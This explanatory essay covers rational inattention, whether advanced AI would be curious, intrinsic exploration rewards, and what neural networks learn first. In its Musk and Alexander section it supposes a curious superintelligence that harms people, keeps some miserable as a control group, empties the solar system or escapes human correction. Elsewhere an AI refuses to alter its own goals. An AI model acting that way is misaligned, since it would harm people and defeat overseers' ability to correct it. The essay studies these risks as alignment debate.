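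People also have to pursue one line of thought at a time. At a party they follow one conversation, though following many would be more useful, and chess grandmasters consider lines of play one after another. AI systems can run many copies in parallel and can act much faster than people. Zheng and Meister note that StarCraft tournaments let machines play against people only if the organisers slow the machines to a human rate of action.

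### What to ignore when attention has a price

Economists have a model of what a learner with limited capacity should ignore. In *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003), the economist Christopher Sims assumed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of finite capacity. He wanted to explain why people and firms react so sluggishly to news that is freely available. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review a version in which the learner can take in as much as it likes but pays for each unit. It minimises

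E(loss) + λI

where I is the amount of information it takes in, measured by how much its uncertainty falls on average, and λ is the price of a unit. The learner chooses what kind of information to get as well as how much.

Suppose there are three independent unknowns, each with a normal distribution of variance 1. The learner has to estimate all three, and the loss from each error is its square times an importance weight. The weights are 8, 2 and 0.5. If v is the variance that remains after the learner has paid attention to an unknown of weight w, the expected loss is wv and the information taken in is ½ ln(1/v). The learner therefore chooses each v to minimise

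wv + (λ/2) ln(1/v)

Setting the derivative w − λ/(2v) to zero gives v = λ/(2w). Paying attention can't leave the learner more uncertain than it was at the start, so the full answer is

v = min(1, λ/(2w))

| Price | Variance left, weight 8 | Variance left, weight 2 | Variance left, weight 0.5 | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 bits |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 bits |
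| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 4.5 bits |

(The price is per natural unit of information, which is about 1.44 bits.)

At a price of 8, the learner attends only to the first unknown and ignores the other two, even though it still loses something from errors about them. At a price of 2 it attends to the first two, and at 0.5 to all three. An unknown gets attention once the price falls below twice its weight, so lowering the price makes the learner attend to more unknowns, in an order set by its goals. Sims's original version, with a fixed capacity, gives the same answers. A learner limited to 2 bits would divide them as in the second row.

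*Organization Design for Complex Worlds* (2026) calls the general solution "water-filling". The learner attends to each unknown until the expected loss remaining from it falls to a common level, here half the price, and ignores any unknown whose expected loss was already below that level. So the learner can ignore an unknown either because it matters little or because the learner was already fairly sure of it.

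The price of attention also affects how much learners with different goals have in common. Suppose a second learner has the weights reversed, so that the third unknown matters most to it. At a price of 8, each learner attends to a single unknown, and they have none in common. At a price of 0.5, each attends to all three, though with different precision. A lower price could therefore make the knowledge of very different agents overlap more. It could also prolong an AI system's interest in people, because the system might still learn about them when they mattered only slightly to its goals, if the price were close to zero. If people did not matter to its goals at all, it would not learn about them at any positive price.

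Partial attention makes a learner's estimates sluggish, which is the effect Sims wanted to explain. When half the variance remains, as with the first unknown at a price of 8, the learner's best estimate moves on average only half as far as the truth. In another example from Maćkowiak and colleagues, an employer decides whether to hire an applicant. If the employer already expects people from the applicant's group to be well above or well below the standard, looking at the individual may not be worth the effort. The employer then accepts or rejects the applicant based on that expectation and never discovers the exceptions.

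Working out what to ignore could itself take a lot of attention, so Maćkowiak and colleagues say the model fits repeated decisions best. A manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day has learned where to look, but a driver probably won't pick out exactly the right information in time when a tyre bursts on a nearby car. Sims's measure of how much attention a task takes is also open to doubt. People find it much harder to tell 49 balls from 51 than 10 from 90, yet on his measure answering either question takes the same amount of attention. Maćkowiak and colleagues think many of the model's qualitative predictions would hold under other measures, including that people learn more about what matters more to them.

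### Which limits still bind AI systems

AI systems have limits of their own. A language model can work only with the text that fits into its context. Longer text also costs more to process. In a standard transformer, attention compares every token's query with every token's key, so doubling the text quadruples the number of scores. This expense is one reason an agent that could read all fifty files in a folder may open only two. Still, human short-term memory holds about seven chunks, according to Xie and Alanwar, whereas a model's context can hold whole books. A model can compare two long contracts clause by clause without first summarizing them.

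The difficulty of learning after deployment is a more serious limitation. Because a deployed model's weights hardly change, it has to rely on its context and notes for anything new. Dupoux and colleagues argue that a larger training set would not solve this, because real life keeps changing and always includes cases that no training set covered. They are also concerned about a shortage of good new text to train on. Systems can learn by acting instead, but this often takes very many trials, even for simple tasks. That is practical in a video game, where a computer can run the trials quickly, but much less so in a hospital.

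Real-world experiments are slow and expensive for people as well. Lange and Kording suggest that this is partly why people rehearse actions in their heads and draw on what they know of similar objects. In *Rational Inattention*, Sims (2006) distinguishes the time and money such investigations take from the effort of attention. Running a clinical trial, asking a focus group which package it prefers and stepping outside to see if it is raining can each settle a question with two equally likely answers, and so yield one bit. But measuring them in bits doesn't help a decision-maker, because the time and money they take don't depend on the amount of information. A faster mind would analyse the trial's results sooner, but it would still have to wait for the patients to recover.

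The resources needed to obtain a unit of information therefore vary from one unknown to another, and they vary differently for people and AI systems. Suppose a person needs 2 units of resources per unit of information about each of the three unknowns above. An AI system that gives the unknowns the same weights needs only 0.5 for the second and third, which it can look up in long documents, but 20 for the first, which only an experiment can reveal. The person attends to the first two unknowns. The AI system learns more than the person about the second and third but nothing about the first, which matters most to both of them. Measuring an experiment's resource use per bit ignores Sims's warning, but the conclusion requires only that experiments take many more resources than reading. Even an AI system with human goals could therefore miss different things than a human would.

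People tend to neglect information that is long, tedious or spread over many documents, while an AI system is more likely to neglect what is recent, local, unwritten or slow to find out. A nurse who has worked on the same ward for a year may know which lift sticks and which patients play down their pain, but she is unlikely ever to read ten years of the hospital's purchasing records. An AI system at the hospital might read them all in an afternoon and notice that one supplier's gloves tear more often than the others'. It would know about the lift only if somebody had told it, and would forget by the next session unless it kept a note.

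These are the limits of current systems, but every physical system has some limits, so any AI system will have priorities. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites a calculation that a kilogram of matter in a one-litre volume can store at most about 10^31 bits and perform at most about 10^51 operations per second. In the example above, even a price of 0.001 leaves the learner sixteen times more uncertain about the third unknown than about the first, although the remaining errors would hardly matter. The real world contains far more than three unknowns, so a more capable system would always have further questions that were not quite worth pursuing.

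An AI system must have some priorities, but they may not be human ones. Griffiths's argument suggests that they would be only if the system faced something like the human combination of limits. His example is an autonomous space probe, which has little power, a slow link to Earth and decisions to make before anyone can advise it. He expects such a machine to resemble people more than most machines do.

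## Whether an advanced AI would have curiosity of its own

An agent that seeks information only for its use will drop a subject once it stops affecting the agent's decisions, while curious people often carry on. Whether an advanced AI would carry on too depends on whether it wanted knowledge for its own sake. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that it probably would not. Their argument appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their 2025 book about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

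In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares separates several things that people call "curiosity". The word can mean a set of useful behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and investigating it until one can explain it. It can also mean the drive by which evolution produced those behaviours in animals, or something that people value as part of a good life. Soares agrees that a capable AI would need the behaviours, but denies that it would therefore have to value curiosity or be curious in the way people are.

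### Curiosity as one method among several

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could seek out new information without enjoying discovery. It could estimate what information is likely to be worth, including the chance of a useful surprise, and investigate whenever the estimate was high enough. They are responding to the usual argument that an AI would have to be curious, which is that useful information turns up in unexpected places, so an agent that took no delight in discovery would miss much of it and might even die for lack of one crucial fact. On this argument, a superintelligence without curiosity would surely give itself some. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the premise but call the argument a false dilemma between a mind that enjoys finding things out and one that never tries to.

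Human curiosity involves more than investigation requires. A curious person feels an impulse to investigate, enjoys finding the answer, approves of being curious, and may even feel fond of other curious creatures, such as a raccoon fiddling with a container in the trash. An agent could investigate without any of these feelings, just as the chess program Stockfish beats the best human players without looking forward to winning.

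Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that human curiosity is well tuned to what is useful. For a long time people were satisfied with an angry Thor as the explanation of lightning, while the mathematical explanation, which is far more useful, often bores students. Curiosity evolved long before science existed, and evolution has not had time to adjust it. A superintelligence could notice which kinds of inquiry had become useful and redirect its efforts much faster. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think that even an AI that started with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation, which would never distract it with useless puzzle games.

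An AI without curiosity would not adopt it for the pleasure either. An AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes could correctly predict that if it rewired itself to seek happiness, it would be happy and would never want to change back. It could also predict that it would make fewer cubes. Since it chooses based on the number of cubes, it would stay as it is. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a pill for curiosity to a drug that would delight people whenever they opened a car door. Few people would want the drug, because they open car doors to get into cars.

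The titanium example also limits the argument about replacement. An agent that judges changes to itself by its present goals will keep whatever it now wants for its own sake, so an AI that wanted discovery for its own sake would refuse to delete that desire, just as the cube-maker refuses happiness. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in a footnote, where they expect pressure towards efficiency in AIs that don't otherwise prefer an emotional way of pursuing information.

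Whether an advanced AI would have curiosity of its own depends a lot on what training instills. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may come to value some instrumental strategies for their own sake, as humans did. An AI that earned rewards early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about information. They are more confident that such instincts would not be exactly like human curiosity.

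### Boredom and the endless cheesecake

An AI agent can decide when to try something new without feeling bored. It can weigh exploration, which may reveal a better option, against exploitation, which means using the best option it knows. Suppose one lever gives 6 points per pull. An untried lever gives either 10 points on every pull, with a probability of one quarter, or 2 points on every pull. Trying it once yields 4 points on average, 2 fewer than the familiar lever. But one time in four the agent discovers a lever that is 4 points better, which adds an average of 1 point to every later turn. With two turns left, the agent should stay with the familiar lever, which yields 12 points, because exploring yields an average of 11. With four turns left, it should explore, because that yields an average of 25 points, compared with 24 from the familiar lever.

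A longer future justifies more exploration, so a long-lived AI would have reason to explore more than a person does, but it might also have reason to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that has a billion galaxies and cares only about consuming tasty cheesecake. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it spends a million years and one galaxy, only about a billionth of its resources, trying every plausible kind once. It also explores every technology that has the slightest chance of helping. Once further improvements become negligible, it makes no mistake by its own standards when it turns the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that until the end of time.

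Boredom can move people on to a new subject even when the old one is still the best source of what they enjoy. An agent that only weighs exploration against exploitation moves on only if it expects to find something better, so its interests could narrow permanently once it no longer does.

### Why a learner might need a drive

The calculation that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind often can't be done, because in basic research nobody can list the possible answers or the actions they would call for. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for more than two thousand years before anyone used them to encrypt messages, so Euclid could not have based a decision to study them on an estimate of that use.

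An agent without a curiosity drive can follow a general policy of exploring, such as spending a tenth of its time on things that merely seem odd. Yudkowsky and Soares propose something close to this. Such an agent might behave just like one with a curiosity drive for a long time. But if looking into odd things stopped being useful, only the agent with the drive would keep doing it.

A commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* objects that a superintelligence could use planning to behave curiously, but it has to become a superintelligence first. Early in training, a system can't plan well, and if it rarely succeeds at its task, it gets little reward to learn from. A reward for exploring gives it something more to learn from. The commenter therefore expects powerful AI systems to have curiosity drives unless developers make quite a big effort to build them without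 them.

A drive to seek out the unfamiliar could outlast its usefulness. Reinforcement strengthens the tendencies that led to reward, whether or not they will still be useful later. A system that has been rewarded over millions of steps for seeking out the unfamiliar may come to want it for its own sake, much as people still crave sugar although it is no longer scarce. Developers could stop the reward once the system was capable enough to explore for practical reasons, but the tendency might persist because it was already in the system's weights.

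A longer comment under the same post argues that curiosity emerges only if a learner has an environment that is neither too predictable nor too random, the ability to act on what it learns, a memory, and a life long enough to benefit from exploring. If any of these is missing, curiosity is not useful and training will not produce it. Machines can also get the benefits of curiosity in other ways. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain, but a manufacturer could copy trained weights into every robot cat. A developer could also give each robot in a large fleet a different theory of the world and have it act on that theory without ever doubting it. The fleet's shared model would then learn from the robots' successes and failures. Recordings of people may further reduce the need for exploration, since they already include many experiments, some of them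 reckless.

These conditions suggest that a curiosity drive is most likely in a system that learns alone, over a long time, in a place that people have documented poorly, such as Griffiths's space probe. A chatbot trained on most of the internet needs one much less.

### Five ways to reward exploration

Designers who want an agent to explore can add an intrinsic reward to its training, and they have several to choose from. The simplest is prediction error:

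r = −log p(o | h)

where p is the probability that the agent gave to an observation o before making it, given its history h. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, a draft research agenda for curious agents, uses this quantity as the agent's predictive loss. It is also the loss that language models minimise in pretraining. An agent that receives it as a reward seeks out whatever it predicts badly, and has to move on once it has learned to predict it.

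Csaky prefers learning progress, which rewards the improvement in prediction:

r = L(θ_old; D) − L(θ_new; D)

Here L is the total prediction error over a stretch of experience D, and θ_old and θ_new are the agent's weights before and after an update. In Csaky's version, D comes after the update, so the agent gains nothing from memorising past observations unless that helps it predict new ones. Csaky also subtracts penalties for observing, acting, computing and remembering, so the agent has to weigh what it learns against the resources it uses.

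Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, define three more quantities in order to compare how people and AI agents explore a video game. State entropy measures how varied the agent's experience has been:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

where p(s) is the share of its time that the agent has spent in state s. If it divides 100 turns equally among four rooms, the entropy is 2 bits. If it spends 97 turns in one room and one in each of the others, the entropy is only about 0.24 bits.

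Information gain is the fall in the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. If M stands for the unknown rules of the environment, then

IG = H(M | h) − H(M | h, o)

This is hard to compute in a complicated world, so Lidayan and colleagues approximate it by counting. If the agent has already taken an action N times in a given state, doing it again adds

log(2 + N) − log(1 + N)

The first attempt is therefore worth 1 bit, the second about 0.58 and the tenth about 0.14. The approximation makes exploration easy to reward but can be misleading, because an agent can collect a lot of supposed information by trying every action everywhere, even if most actions do nothing.

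Empowerment measures how much influence the agent has over what happens next:

E(s) = max_p(a) I(S′; A | s)

where I is the information that the agent's action A provides about the next state S′, and the maximum is over all the ways it could choose its actions. Four doors that lead to four different rooms give the agent 2 bits of empowerment. Four buttons that do nothing give it none.

Agents with these rewards would behave very differently from one another. In a library, an agent rewarded for state entropy might wander through every room, while an agent rewarded for learning progress would look for books it could almost understand. An agent rewarded for empowerment might look for the keys, because they would give it more control over where it could go. So even if an advanced AI turned out to be curious, we would still know little about what it wanted to learn.

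Two agents with the same reward could also have different interests if their abilities differ. A reward for learning progress draws a learner to material just beyond its present ability. Csaky points out that a person a thousand years ago could hardly have been curious about differential topology, a branch of modern geometry. A system far more capable than people might likewise be curious about material that people would find meaningless.

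### The noisy television

Rewarding an agent for prediction error has a well-known flaw called the noisy-TV problem. Suppose an agent exploring a maze comes across a television that shows a new random picture at every moment. If there are 1,000 equally likely pictures, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of 1/1,000, so every look yields an error of about 10 bits, however long the agent has been watching. A familiar corridor yields almost no error, so the agent stops exploring the maze and watches the television. Lidayan and colleagues cite 2018 work by Burda and colleagues for the finding that intrinsic rewards can make agents fixate on random noise.

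| Reward | Well-known corridor | Machine with a rule the agent can learn | Random television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Almost none | High until the agent learns the rule | High forever |
| Learning progress | None | High while the agent is learning | None once the agent knows the pictures are random |
| State entropy | Low | Depends on how many states the machine has | High if every picture counts as a state |
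| Information gain, by counting | Low | Falls with repetition | High for as long as new pictures appear |
| Empowerment | Depends on the exits | High if the controls work | None if the agent can't affect the picture |

Learning progress avoids the trap because the old and new weights both have an error of 10 bits on the television, so the measured progress is zero. Another response is to train several networks on the same experience and reward the agent for finding things on which their predictions differ. Their predictions differ when they have only half learned a rule. For the television, they all eventually predict that every picture is equally likely, so the agent is no longer rewarded for watching it.

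Counting needs a different remedy, since every random picture can look like a new discovery. Lidayan and colleagues group similar states together so that, for example, trees in slightly different positions don't count as new. This works, but someone has to decide which differences matter, and the agent inherits that person's view of what is interesting.

Learning progress also has a weakness. A pattern that is too hard for the agent yields no progress, so at first it looks like noise. An encrypted message is an extreme case. An agent that relied too heavily on learning progress would abandon subjects it could have learned later or slowly. People can make the opposite mistake, as the players in Ten and colleagues' experiment did when they kept returning to the random game.

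### Musk's proposal

Elon Musk hopes that curiosity would make a superintelligence safe. When he launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he argued that a maximally curious AI would be on humanity's side because a world with humanity is much more interesting than one without it, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to choose whose morality to use.

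Musk repeated the idea in 2026. In January he said on Peter Diamandis's podcast Moonshots that truth would keep AI from going insane, curiosity would lead it to foster sentience, and a sense of beauty would make the future great. In July, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he said the most important thing for AI safety is that AI be truth-seeking and curious.

Musk most recently restated the proposal in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, which aired on October 20, 2026. According to an edited Chinese translation, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk said that an AI with a desire to understand the universe would naturally regard human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution, and that a human society spreading to other planets contains far more information than a dead universe. He also expected a superintelligence to treat people roughly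 as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without interfering.

The blogger Scott Alexander responded to the original version in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). His first objection is that curiosity need not favour humans. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their experiments usually harm the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human flourishing, and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might lose interest once it had learned enough, just as scientists who built colonies of contented rats then went back to less pleasant experiments. It might decide that simulations were a more efficient way to study people. Or it might be interested in the wrong aspect of humans, for example if fingerprints turned out to be more complex than cooking.

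The formal definitions of curiosity support this objection, because none of them includes how well people's lives go. An AI rewarded for learning progress would be interested in people only as long as it kept getting better at predicting them. An AI rewarded for empowerment would value people as something to control. An AI rewarded for state entropy would favour putting people in as many different situations as possible, pleasant or not.

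Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to install a chosen goal. Reinforcement rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. An AI might uncover Mayan cities in Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune, and so pass every test of curiosity, while actually wanting to know the position of every atom in the solar system. The easiest way to know that could be to empty the solar system. It might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people from having children because children would complicate matters. Or it might measure interest by complexity and replace people with random noise, a larger version of the noisy-television problem.

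Alexander grants that every developer has this problem, but thinks Musk's plan makes it harder to correct. People could order an obedient AI to try being curious, and order it to stop if it began dissecting them. If they started with a curious AI, they would have no such control.

Musk gave his best reply to the first objection in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asked why an AI would not turn people into something even more interesting. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would get the AI only a minuscule increase in the number of robots, all of them identical, and that it would lose the chance to see how humanity developed. This is a better argument than the comparison between Earth and Mars, because it rests on the gain being small and the loss permanent. Earth has only about 0.2% of the mass of the solar system's planets, so an AI that could use the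 other planets would gain little by using Earth too. A curious AI also can't know in advance what it will later want to ask about people. Simulations might not satisfy it, since it could build them only from what it already knew.

The reply is strongest against the fear that an AI would kill everyone for raw materials. It is weaker if the AI could scan people in great detail and keep only the scans, which would need much less room than a living civilisation. The reply also gives the AI no reason to let people live well or decide anything for themselves. Musk's own comparison with a nature reserve supports part of this objection, since the chimpanzees did not choose the reserve's borders.

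Musk argued that anyone who builds working technology has to respect the truth, because a rocket may blow up if its designer makes a mistake. Patel objected that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries in physics, so being truth-seeking in one field does not make someone safe to trust with power. Musk replied that most of those physicists had to be very truth-seeking for their work to succeed, and that people stuck in a system may not believe in it. His argument gives good reason to expect that a capable AI would learn physics, but not that it would care about people.

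Musk responded to the difficulty of installing goals by telling Patel that his claims were only probabilities and that trying was better than not trying. He also rejects the obedient AI that Alexander prefers, because he thinks people could not stay in control of anything vastly more intelligent than themselves. If he is right, an AI's values matter more than its obedience in the long run. But developers would then have to get those values right without being able to correct them later, which would make Alexander's second objection more serious.

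Musk does not rely on curiosity alone. He told Patel that he would remind Grok, xAI's model, to expand human consciousness. In a later interview, released on December 1 and translated by Huxiu (2026), he suggested that an AI could aim to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. An AI that had really adopted either aim would have a reason to look after people even if it found them uninteresting.

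## What training makes a neural network learn first, and which features it uses

A neural network learns some things before others even if it has no goals and does not explore. A language model doesn't choose its text in pretraining, but it learns common words long before rare ones. This order results from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. After each batch of examples, gradient descent changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so a pattern that would remove a lot of error changes them more than one that would remove a little.

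### Why strong patterns come first

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) calculated exactly the order in which a simple kind of network learns. A deep linear network has several layers of weights but can only multiply and add. Theirs has two layers and learns which properties belong to which things. One small example uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The canary and the salmon can move, and each of the four also has a property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). Singular value decomposition splits a table of things and their properties into separate patterns and gives each a strength, s, according to how much of the table it explains. The pattern that separates animals from plants is stronger than the one that separates the canary from the salmon.

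Suppose the weights start out tiny, so that the network's own version of each pattern has a strength of only ε. After training for a time t, that strength has grown to

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/ε)

where τ depends on the size of the training steps and the number of examples. It comes within ε of its full value, s, at about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

The logarithm varies little, so the learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's strength. With τ = 1 and ε = 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 takes ln(4000)/4, or about 2.1, to learn, and a pattern of strength 1 takes ln(1000), or about 6.9. The weak pattern takes 3.3 times as long, and this ratio approaches 4 as ε shrinks.

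| Time | Share learned, strength 4 | Share learned, strength 1 | Share learned of either pattern with one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.3% | 39% |
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2 | over 99% | 5% | 86% |
| 3.5 | over 99% | 52% | 97% |
| 5 | over 99% | 96% | 99% |

A network with a single layer of weights learns both patterns at the same relative speed, so in this model the order comes from depth. In the two-layer network, each layer changes in proportion to the weights in the other. Learning is very slow while the weights in both layers are tiny, but it speeds up as they grow, and this happens sooner for a strong pattern. The weak pattern seems to be missing for a long time, then goes from 10% to 90% complete between times 2.4 and 4.6.

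Children seem to learn in a similar way. Saxe and colleagues cite evidence that children generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and that long periods of little change can end in an abrupt reorganisation. Their calculation assumes slow learning, uncorrelated inputs and a linear network, which cannot represent most of what a modern network can. But in earlier simulations, a nonlinear network also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items.

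Like the pretraining loss, this order doesn't depend on how much a fact matters to anyone. A network trained on a table of fungi would probably learn that most mushrooms have stems well before it learned that death caps are deadly.

### The order in which children and models learn words

Psychologists know roughly when children learn particular words, so researchers can compare children with language models. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained four models on books and Wikipedia and tracked 611 words from a checklist that parents use to report a toddler's vocabulary. They counted a word as learned once the model's average −log p for it had fallen halfway from chance level to its eventual minimum. For children, they used the age at which half of children say the word.

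A word's frequency alone explained 91 to 94% of the variation in when the models learned it, but only about 1% of the variation in when children did. Children learned concrete words earlier, but concreteness made no difference to when the models learned a word. Children also learned short words earlier, while the models learned long ones earlier, perhaps because short words tend to have more meanings. Children learning English learned nouns first, then verbs and adjectives, and function words such as "the" last, whereas the two models that read only from left to right learned verbs and adjectives before nouns and function words.

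The models' learning somewhat resembled children's. Like children, three of the four models were slower to learn words that tend to occur in long sentences. The models first predicted words from their overall frequency, then roughly from the previous word, and only later from wider context. This is about what one would expect if models first learn the patterns that reduce error the most.

These models were trained on Wikipedia, but more recent studies have used speech that children actually hear. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained small models on transcripts of recordings made from children's viewpoint in 20 English-speaking families. They then used how well the models predicted each word to estimate when children learn it. This worked no better than using the word's frequency, and models trained on a larger archive of speech to children did no better either.

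Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, tested whether the order in which language models learn words helps predict the order in which children learn them. Adding the models' learning order to a statistical model that already included frequency, concreteness and word class did not improve its predictions. Giving a network a child's amount and kind of text is therefore not enough to make it learn words in a child's order. The models also lacked much else that children have, such as the experience of seeing objects and wanting them.

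What the models learned depended heavily on whose home the text came from. Feng and Frank trained models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes, and every child's models predicted speech from that child's home better than speech from the others. About 95% of the advantage came from words missing from the model's own training text, although these made up only 6% of the words tested. They may include family names and household objects, which a model could predict a little better after training on text from the same home, even if the whole word never appeared there. Scores on grammar tests varied little from child to child.

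Children also speed up in a way that these models do not. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed repeated vocabulary reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In Frank's model, the odds that a child of age t says a given word grow in proportion to

t^κ

If every word a child heard counted the same at any age, κ would be 1, and doubling the child's age would double the odds. Estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by more than a thousand. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. For small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the comparable exponent was about 1.

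Parents' reports measure how much a child talks as well as how many words the child knows. The study shows that children's learning accelerates, but it doesn't establish why. Frank suggests that their memory and processing speed improve, and that they use the language they know to work out new words. If the second explanation is right, early learning affects what can be learned next much more in a child than in such a model.

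### Whether networks see shapes or textures

The order in which a network learns features can also affect which ones it ends up using. A photograph of a cat shows the cat's outline and fur, and either may be enough to predict the label. Once a network can predict the label from the fur, little error remains to drive it to learn the outline.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether people and networks rely more on shape or texture to recognise objects. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and asked people and networks to sort them into 16 categories. The four networks were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build up an image from small local patches, trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Among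 answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while the networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a network design that researchers still use as a standard of comparison, chose the shape 22.1% of the time.

ResNet-50 could learn to use shape if texture stopped being useful. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training pictures in the styles of random paintings, its shape score rose from 22% to 81%. They also tested a network limited to patches nine pixels square, too small to show an outline. Its top five predictions included the correct label 70% of the time on ordinary photographs, but only 10% of the time on repainted pictures. ImageNet evidently contains enough local clues that a network can do well without learning whole shapes.

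Later studies found several faults in the test. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often could not tell what the textures were supposed to be. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, participants scored 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures. The test's score is also a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

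*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that the texture filled the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. The background seems to matter a lot. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures had.

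Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed away texture, and 83% after they cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces. With a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up small parts such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The network therefore relied mainly on local shape. ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% on the same test, and a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65%. The networks closest to people had learned from pictures paired with text.

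On the original test, a large gap remains between networks and humans. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, report a shape bias of 20 to 40% for typical networks, compared with 90% for four-year-olds. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) found that standard networks mostly followed texture, although guidance from language during training shifted them towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that models which learn to generate images also rely more on shape than traditional classifiers do.

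The original figures of 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50 probably exaggerate the difference, since Burgert and colleagues' method gives a gap of only 11 to 14 points between people and the better-trained networks. They also found that models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture, as one would expect if training favours whatever predicts the label in the data.

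### Patterns that people do not see

Some patterns that predict labels are invisible to people. An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these errors, which researchers had tended to regard as malfunctions, occur because the network uses patterns that do predict the label.

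For them, a feature f is any number that one can calculate from an image x. If the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, the feature is useful when

E[ y f(x) ] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero, which means that it tends to point towards the correct label. It is robustly useful when

E[ min_δ y f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

for some γ above zero, where δ is the most damaging change that an adversary is allowed to make. Suppose a measure of pointed ears scores 0.8 on the first formula, and no invisible change can lower it by more than 0.1. It is robust. A faint pattern in the pixels scores only 0.3, and an invisible change can lower it by 0.5. The result is −0.2, so the pattern now points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training makes use of both features, because both lower the loss.

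To show that the faint patterns are useful on their own, Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs of ten kinds of object and altered each one invisibly until an ordinary network misclassified it, for example by taking a dog for a cat. They then relabelled each photograph to match the mistake, so to a person the collection looked like the old photographs with wrong labels. A new network trained only on this collection got 63.3% right when tested on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

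The wrong labels in that experiment were random, so slight traces of visible features might have helped the network. In a stricter version, each kind of object always got its own particular wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from visible features would then call dogs "cats" in the test and do worse than chance. The new network still got 43.7% right.

Not every adversarial example works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that use features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of weights. People may also be able to see the patterns to some extent. In experiments described in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people looked at adversarial images and guessed which labels a computer would give them. They did well above chance on most of the images.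 Those images may have been less subtle than the ones in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, but people who looked for something in them could evidently see it.

Ilyas and colleagues point out that ears and tails are no more natural to a network than any other equally predictive feature. An explanation of the network's answers in terms of ears and tails may therefore be easy to follow but incomplete, because it leaves out patterns that people have no words for.

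### Whether better vision models are more like the primate visual system

If networks use features that people don't, one might hope that they grow out of it as they improve. For some years they seemed to. Researchers showed the same pictures to networks and to monkeys, and found that networks which recognised objects more accurately also predicted the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex better. (This region, at a late stage of the visual system, helps primates recognise objects.)

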